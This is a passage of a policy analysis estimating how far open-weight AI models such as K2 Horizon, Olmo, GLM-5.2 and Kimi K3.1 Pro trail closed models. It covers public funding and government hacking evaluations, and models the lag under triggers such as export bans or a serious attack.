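K2 Horizon comes closest to the commercial models. In the results on IFM's download page, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, it beats Thinking Machines' first Inkling on 13 of 18 tests but loses to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 14 of the 17 for which both have scores. GLM-5.2 had been open since June, so K2 Horizon was more than two months behind the best open models when it came out in September.

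A personal web page, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matches each record-setting open model to the earliest closed model with the same Artificial Analysis score. It matches GLM-5.2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which is 3.4 months older. By early December 2026, then, K2 Horizon was at least five months behind the best open models and at least eight months behind the best closed ones. Both figures are minimums because K2 Horizon does not quite reach GLM-5.2's level.

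Those estimates are based on tests that IFM selected, but the independent index gives broadly similar results. In August, Willison recorded Qwen3.8 27B one point below GLM-5.2, and on the current version of the index Qwen3.8 27B is two points above K2 Horizon. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives K2 Horizon a higher score of 31, but that score evidently comes from another version of the index, so it does not put K2 Horizon level with Inkling 2 Small.

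MBZUAI seems to be catching up. Its previous large model had 70 billion parameters, and the technical report, *K2-V2* (December 2025), claims only that the model approached the performance of Qwen3-235B, an open model then seven months old. South Korea may be close behind. AIScroll's *South Korea Breaks Into US-China AI Top Tier*, a weak source, puts a preview of Upstage's Solar in the 40s on an older index, at a time when Chinese models were in the 50s.

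Olmo is much further back. In The Decoder's table, Olmo 3 does worse than Qwen3 32B, a model of the same size released seven months earlier, on 10 of 17 measures. Ai2 has since released only a modest update to its 32-billion-parameter model, so Olmo is at least 19 months behind open models of its size. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's later training, writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that fully open methods for that stage of training are about as far behind as they have ever been and are falling further back. Companies have moved on to training models for long, multi-step tasks, and they publish few details.

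### What published data and code add

Ai2 publishes Olmo's training data, code and the versions saved during training as well as its weights, so another team could repeat the work and improve it. Artificial Analysis (2025) scores models on this kind of openness, based on their licences and what the developer discloses about data and methods. Olmo 3.1 32B and Apertus 70B both score 89 out of 100, while Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2, which is unusually open for a company's model, scores 67.

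K2 Horizon may not be as open as its launch suggested. MBZUAI announced that every model came with its training data and code. But IFM's download page says that only the final weights of the largest model are out and that the data and training code "will be released". The same page also has links labelled as data and training code. Outsiders can't rebuild the model until both are complete.

Published training data also lets people check a developer's claims. Outsiders could not settle whether benchmark answers had leaked into Llama 4's training data, but anyone can search Olmo's training data for benchmark questions. Researchers can also trace a model's factual errors or biases back to its training documents, which they could not do with the weights alone.

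For a cautious company, the legal position is simpler too. Olmo, Apertus and K2 Horizon all use the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no revenue limits or excluded regions. On the estimates above, Olmo and Apertus are below the 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and K2 Horizon is very probably below it too. The Apertus team also left out material from websites that had opted out of AI training. But publishing training data makes it easier for copyright holders to find their work in it and sue, a risk that a company largely avoids by keeping its data secret.

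### Whether they would last

Public projects do not have to earn money from their models, so they have no commercial reason to close them. But they depend on grants and a few experts, and Ai2 lost several leaders and researchers in 2026. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left because he wanted to work on the largest models. Bill Hilf, the chair of Ai2's board, said it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit," according to GeekWire. Hanna Hajishirzi, who led Olmo and the NSF project, went to Microsoft, and Lambert left later.

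The Decoder reports that Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation created under Paul Allen's instructions, now prefers applied AI to costly work on frontier models and is replacing annual funding with grants for specific proposals. Hilf says that the 2026 programmes are fully funded and that the NSF award is unaffected. Ai2 will therefore probably keep publishing for several years, but there is little sign that it will try to match Moonshot.

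If Ai2 stopped releasing Olmo models, another institute could use the published data and code to continue the series without Ai2's permission. That may be a better guarantee of future releases than a promise from any one organisation, although the new team would still need funding.

### Maintaining the last commercial model

Public laboratories could be more useful improving the last good commercial release than training a rival from scratch. Ai2 did this in 2024 with its Tülu 3 project, which started from the base models behind Meta's Llama 3 and tried to improve on Meta's post-training. A public laboratory could do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, within the terms of Moonshot's licence.

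Suppose it trained K3.1 Pro on another trillion tokens of recent text, to bring its knowledge up to date. That would take about

6 × (104 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP

This is a little over half the compute used for Olmo 3.1 32B and would cost about $800,000 under the table's assumptions, or nearly $5 million at Upstage's efficiency. Reinforcement learning might then improve the model's skills, as it did when Moonshot turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro.

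Nobody outside Moonshot has the original training data, which makes this difficult. Models tend to forget old material when they train on new text, and developers usually prevent this by mixing in some of the old data. A public laboratory would have to use a substitute, perhaps Olmo's. Its model would also inherit any hidden flaws in K3.1 Pro. A government that wanted a national model might dislike depending on a Chinese one, as Naver found out. Still, for users who just want a good open model, this looks like the best value for a small public budget.

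### Proposals for a larger effort

The ATOM Project, which Lambert started in 2025, argues for American laboratories that build open models with at least 10,000 leading chips. Renting 10,000 Blackwell chips at $4 an hour each costs about $350 million a year. Ai2's award comes to $30 million a year, less than a tenth of that.

A laboratory with 10,000 chips would have enough compute to compete. On the same assumptions, the chips could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If experiments used 82% of that, about 5 × 10²⁵ would be left for final models, two and a half times the largest Chinese runs in Epoch AI's October estimate. Using Upstage's efficiency instead, with no separate deduction for experiments, gives about 4.7 × 10²⁵. The request is reasonable for matching today's best open models, but it might not secure a lead for long if Chinese runs keep growing.

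In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise a much larger sum, €20 billion, for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A tenth of one gigafactory would meet the ATOM Project's request. But companies would also use the gigafactories, and the plan does not commit anyone to training a public frontier model. OpenEuroLLM's €37.4 million could pay for a final training run as large as the biggest Chinese ones if everything went well, but not for the experiments leading up to it. Free time on public supercomputers would reduce how much of that money goes to computing.

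South Korea's programme is the largest of the grants aimed directly at models. Its planned $380 million is about what one year of the ATOM proposal would cost, but the government is spreading it over several years and teams. Concentrating the money on one team would allow a larger model but leave the country with nothing if that team failed. That is a serious risk, since Meta's Llama 4 disappointed despite a far larger budget.

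### When the funder wants a model closed

Public money does not guarantee an unrestricted release. The Technology Innovation Institute required anyone who wanted to offer Falcon 180B as a hosted service to get separate permission, and Upstage publishes Solar Open 2 under its own licence. A government could also make later grants conditional on keeping weights private. A university that depends on those grants would find it harder to refuse than a company with its own income.

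Whether public models would survive a wave of closures therefore depends on the cause. If companies closed their models to make money, public laboratories could continue as before, but if governments restricted open weights after a serious cyberattack, they would be very unlikely to pay their own institutes to release such models. The projects are spread across several countries, so no single government could directly stop them all. The United States could still slow many of them, because they rely on Nvidia's chips and the United Arab Emirates needs American approval to import the best of those chips.

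For now, officials have little safety reason to block publicly funded releases, since people can already download much more capable models. Under a rule like DeepSeek's, nearly all of these releases would pass with an ordinary assessment. That would change if larger budgets produced a public model good enough to replace Kimi K3.1 Pro. Such a model would raise the same worries about hacking and biological weapons as a commercial one, and the government paying for it might have its own reasons to withhold the weights. Much of the political support for these projects comes from a wish for national independence, which a government could satisfy by sharing the weights only with its own agencies and domestic firms.

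## How far open models would fall behind under each trigger

Estimates from 2026 mostly put the best open models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. Most triggers would leave at least one strong developer still releasing open models, so the lag would grow slowly or not at all. It would grow quickly only if China's leading developers all stopped together, or if nobody was left to replace them.

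### One model, six answers

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and estimates of how far it trails the frontier depend heavily on the test. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers general ability and hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking. The table also includes Z.ai's own claim about coding and a match based on the Artificial Analysis index.

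| Who compared them | Test | Closest closed model | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding, its own results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 at most |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
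| UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 |

Much of the disagreement comes from benchmarks that developers can prepare for. In April, CAISI (2026) ran its own tests, some of them private, on DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's published scores had made the model look about two months behind.

CAISI's method treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The chance that a model completes a task is

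1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then looks for the date when American models reached the same ability. On its scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of completing a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should complete about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of completing.

The private tests widen the measured gap the most. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%. The gap could be wider on PortBench because developers tune their models to public benchmarks, or because PortBench is harder. CAISI's three maths competitions don't distinguish the models, because both scored 96% or more on each.

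CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, which is a reason to read its conclusions with some care. But it committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. The private tests are probably the better guide to how an open model handles unfamiliar work.

### Hacking

UK AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It also ran the models through simulated attacks on company networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on the long attacks, but UK AISI gives that result less weight because it has only a few such simulations. A model with enough hacking skill might also stall because it cannot sustain a long plan. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so their true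 lag may be slightly shorter.

The same institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up. But GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's model well short of that new level. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. In 41 tasks that involved attacking the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the leading models did so in about 20.

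Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's hacking index. The model can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Epoch's four months and Raschka's 93 days

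Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index (ECI) to calculate that open models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months.

For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every score. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. This standard is generous to open models; if they had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months.

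The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Open models trailed by 8 ECI points on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch's scores show the frontier rising by about 13 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, or 15 if the comparison starts with the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At 14 points a year, the gap comes to

8 ÷ (14 ÷ 12) ≈ 7 months

Epoch warns that even its estimates may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their best models.

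*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures. Raschka used an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time and looked for the first public closed model to match each open model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Its weights had come out on 1 December.

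These numbers are less precise than they look because closed models improve in steps. K3.1 Pro matches a level closed models reached with the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so it could have scored somewhat higher or lower and still been 93 days behind.

Estimates of the lag also depend on which closed model they count from, so two very different figures for Llama 3.1 405B can both be right. Raschka puts it only 71 days behind at its release in 2024, counting from the first closed model that was as good. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* counts from GPT-4 and finds that users waited more than a year for this open model to match it.

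A lag in months is also a poor measure of whether a model is worth using. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no one used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although Raschka puts it only 130 days behind at launch. A low price can also make a lagging model worth using. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, the British institute paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 Pro.

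### How the lag grows when releases stop

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a small-scale example of what happens when open models stop improving. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. No better open model came out in the next 29 days, so by 3 December it was 93 days behind.

A closure would continue that pattern until another developer published something better. The estimates from here on are original arithmetic, not published forecasts:

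lag after *t* months = *L*₀ + min(*t*, *D* ÷ *g* + (1 − *r*) × *t*)

- *L*₀ is the lag when the closure begins, in months
- *g* is the frontier's gain per month, in ECI points
- *D* is how many points the successor's best open model falls short of the last leading one
- *r* is the successor's pace relative to the frontier, so 1 means that it improves equally fast

The first term inside the brackets, *t*, applies if people keep using the last good model. The second applies if they switch to the successor, which starts *D* ÷ *g* months further behind and falls another (1 − *r*) months behind every month. Users can choose the better model, so the formula takes the smaller term.

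Suppose the lag starts at 4 months and the frontier gains 14 points a year. The successor starts 3 points short and improves at 80% of the frontier's pace. After a year the lag would be

4 + 3 ÷ (14 ÷ 12) + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 9 months

If no developer kept releasing open models, they would be 16 months behind. A successor would take a little over three months to surpass the old open model, and until then open models would be equally far behind with or without the successor.

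The 3 points are close to the real shortfall if every Chinese developer stopped releasing its best models. By Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo is 84 days (2.8 months) behind K3.1 Pro, or about 3.2 ECI points at the assumed rate. This estimate is rough because it converts a gap on one index into points on another.

### How fast a successor could follow

The past gives some reason for optimism about pace. If Epoch's two averages are comparable, the lag grew by one month between periods whose midpoints are about 21 months apart. That implies a relative pace of roughly

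1 − 1 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.95

Developers kept this up with far less computing power than the leaders. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI. Epoch's model table suggests how that is possible:

| Closed model | ECI score | Training compute | Later open model | ECI score | Training compute | Months later |
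|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 142.0 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 6 |

Catching up with a leading model seems to take much less compute than building it first. DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the compute, and Moonshot came within 2 points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh. These ratios probably understate what catching up takes, because they leave out failed experiments and whatever a developer gained by training on a stronger model's answers. Epoch also labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative.

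The discount may be shrinking. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that training after the initial stage used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would reach 55% by late 2026. Companies reveal little about this later training, and Qian reports that Chinese developers still buy specialised data and practice environments for it.

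Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that tighter limits on rented chips and on distillation could widen the lag of Chinese models from between three and six months to about nine months. The article does not explain the nine-month estimate. If a four-month lag grew to nine months over two years, the relative pace would be about 0.8. A relative pace of 0.8 to 1 therefore seems reasonable even if no developer stops releasing its best models.

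### The seven triggers compared

The first table shows which developers would stop open releases and which would continue under each trigger. For the two commercial triggers, it describes what Meta and Alibaba have already done. For the others, it describes a version serious enough to stop releases, which is not always the most likely version. For example, Chinese officials will probably approve most open releases automatically.

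| Trigger | Who stops | Strongest releaser left | Warning | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's commercial closure | Meta, for its flagships | Moonshot | About eight months | Meta can publish at any time |
| Alibaba's commercial closure | Alibaba, for its flagships | Moonshot | Little | Alibaba can publish unless it needs a licence |
| China refuses export licences | All leading Chinese developers | Amazon | A month for comments, then unknown | Officials must approve releases |
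| United States restricts publication | American developers | Moonshot | None for an order, perhaps four months for a rule | Weeks for an order, longer for a rule |
| Serious attack using an open model | Chinese developers, or everyone | Amazon, or nobody | None | Politically difficult |
| Every leading developer adopts capability thresholds | Developers of models above the thresholds | Whoever wins approval | None until a model is ready | Gets easier as other models improve |
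| Moonshot excludes the European Union | Moonshot, for European users | Next-best developer that licenses to Europe | None | A change of licence |

The second table applies the formula to each of these cases, assuming a starting lag of 4 months and a frontier gain of 14 points a year. Where *r* has two values, the first gives the low estimate and the second the high one. Lags are rounded to whole months.

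| Trigger | *D* | *r* | Lag after 12 months | Lag after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No closure | 0 | 1.0 to 0.8 | 4–6 | 4–9 |
| Meta's commercial closure | 0 | 1.0 to 0.8 | 4–6 | 4–9 |
| Alibaba's commercial closure | 0 | 1.0 to 0.8 | 4–6 | 4–9 |
| China refuses export licences | 3 | 0.9 to 0.6 | 8–11 | 9–16 |
| United States restricts publication | 0 | 1.0 to 0.8 | 4–6 | 4–9 |
| Serious attack using an open model | 3, or no successor | 0.9, or no successor | 8–16 | 9–28 |
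| Capability thresholds | 0 | 0.9 to 0.5 | 5–10 | 6–16 |
| EU exclusion, lawful use in Europe | 3 | 1.0 to 0.8 | 7–9 | 7–11 |

The figures for closures by Meta and Alibaba are the same as for no closure because Moonshot already publishes a better model than either of them does. Their users would lose something, but the best open model would still be available. If Moonshot made the same commercial decision, with Ergo as the best replacement and the same range for pace, open models everywhere would be 7 to 9 months behind after a year, as they would be for lawful European users in the last row.

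In the Chinese case, the successors would mostly be American developers, which have easier access to chips than Moonshot does. That supports a pace as high as 0.9. The lower value of 0.6 is included because American developers would have no new Chinese models to learn from and could publish less without Chinese competition. If China delayed every release by three months instead of refusing approval, the lag would be three months longer.

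A restriction on American publication would hardly change how far open models lag worldwide. If the government also barred American firms from using Chinese models, the best open model available to them might be Ergo, which is about 6.6 months behind on these assumptions. If nobody in Europe released anything better and no American developer got a licence, that lag would grow to about 19 months after a year and 31 after two.

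The range for a serious attack is wide because the outcome depends on which governments respond. In the low estimate, China halts its developers' releases while American releases continue. In the high estimate, every government with a strong developer responds, and publicly funded laboratories also withhold their models. No incident so far has come close to causing that, so the high estimate of 28 months is an outer limit rather than a forecast.

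For capability thresholds, the low value of *r* assumes that committees let open models improve only half as fast as closed ones, and that limits on hacking also hold back programming. If the committees refused every release more capable than existing open models, the lag after a year would be 16 months.

The European figures assume that another developer at about Ergo's level lets Europeans use its models. The worldwide lag would not change.

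Most of these closures would stop publication without stopping development. Moonshot could train privately for two years, then publish its newest model and remove most of the extra lag in a day. A long closure is harder to undo if the developer loses revenue, staff or access to chips during it. A closure would also make the measurements easy to misread, because a growing lag in open models would no longer mean that Chinese developers were falling behind.

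### What matters most

How far open models fall behind depends most on whether anyone keeps releasing them. If someone does, the successor's relative pace matters most, especially in the second year. The table changes one input at a time from the worked example, in which open models are 9 months behind after one year and 11 months behind after two.

| Input changed | Range | Lag after 12 months | Lag after 24 months |
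|---|---|---|---|
| Starting lag, *L*₀ | 3 to 8 months | 8–13 | 10–15 |
| Successor's shortfall, *D* | 0 to 6 points | 6–12 | 9–14 |
| Frontier gain, *g* | 18 to 10 points a year | 8–10 | 11–12 |
| Relative pace, *r* | 1.0 to 0.6 | 7–11 | 7–16 |
| No successor | – | 16 | 28 |

Starting from CAISI's eight-month lag would add four months to the estimate for every trigger, but it would not change which triggers set open models back the most. An error in relative pace, however, grows every month. Relative pace is also the hardest input to predict, because it depends on both whether companies want to publish and how quickly they can improve.

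Further training of the last open model could reduce how far open models fall behind in a freeze. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind at release. If its weights came out on 27 July, as planned, it matched the closed frontier of 23 April. K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by training Kimi K3 further, matches the closed frontier of 1 September. Moonshot therefore gained more than four months of frontier progress without training a new model from scratch. Outsiders lack Moonshot's data, but if they gained half as much by training K3.1 Pro further, the lag after a year without a successor would be about 14 months instead of 16. A successor built on K3.1 Pro could also start with no shortfall, which would cut the one-year estimate for the Chinese case from 8–11 months to 5–9.

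A leak would help only some users. If someone stole and posted a closed flagship, as happened to Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, the lag for anyone willing to use it would shrink to the time since closed models first reached that level of ability. Criminals and hobbyists might benefit at once, but banks and hospitals could not lawfully use the model. There might also never be another leak.

Better defences against distillation would increase the lag more gradually, by lowering the successor's pace. If they reduced *r* from 0.8 to 0.6, they would add 2.4 months to the lag in the first year and another 2.4 in the second. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October and that DeepSeek is already struggling with such obstacles. Stronger defences would hurt a developer that learns mainly from closed models more than one with enough chips and expert data to find its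 own solutions.

Slower sharing of methods might take up to a year to show up in the lag. If American successors kept up a pace of 0.9 for the first year after a Chinese closure and then fell to 0.6, the lag would be 8 months after one year, the same as in the low estimate. After two years it would be nearly 13 months, compared with 9 in the low estimate. A small increase in the lag during the first year would therefore be poor evidence that open development had recovered.

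A pause by the leading closed developers would change the calculation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants them to slow down, but he argues, in a passage Qian quotes, that American companies can safely slow only by as much as their lead over China. During a full pause, a frozen open model's lag in calendar time would grow by a month every month even though the gap in ability had stopped growing, so points are a better measure. The successor in the worked example would start 7.7 ECI points behind the frontier and, at its assumed pace of 0.93 points a month, would catch up in about eight months. It would probably take longer if it had relied on learning from new closed models.
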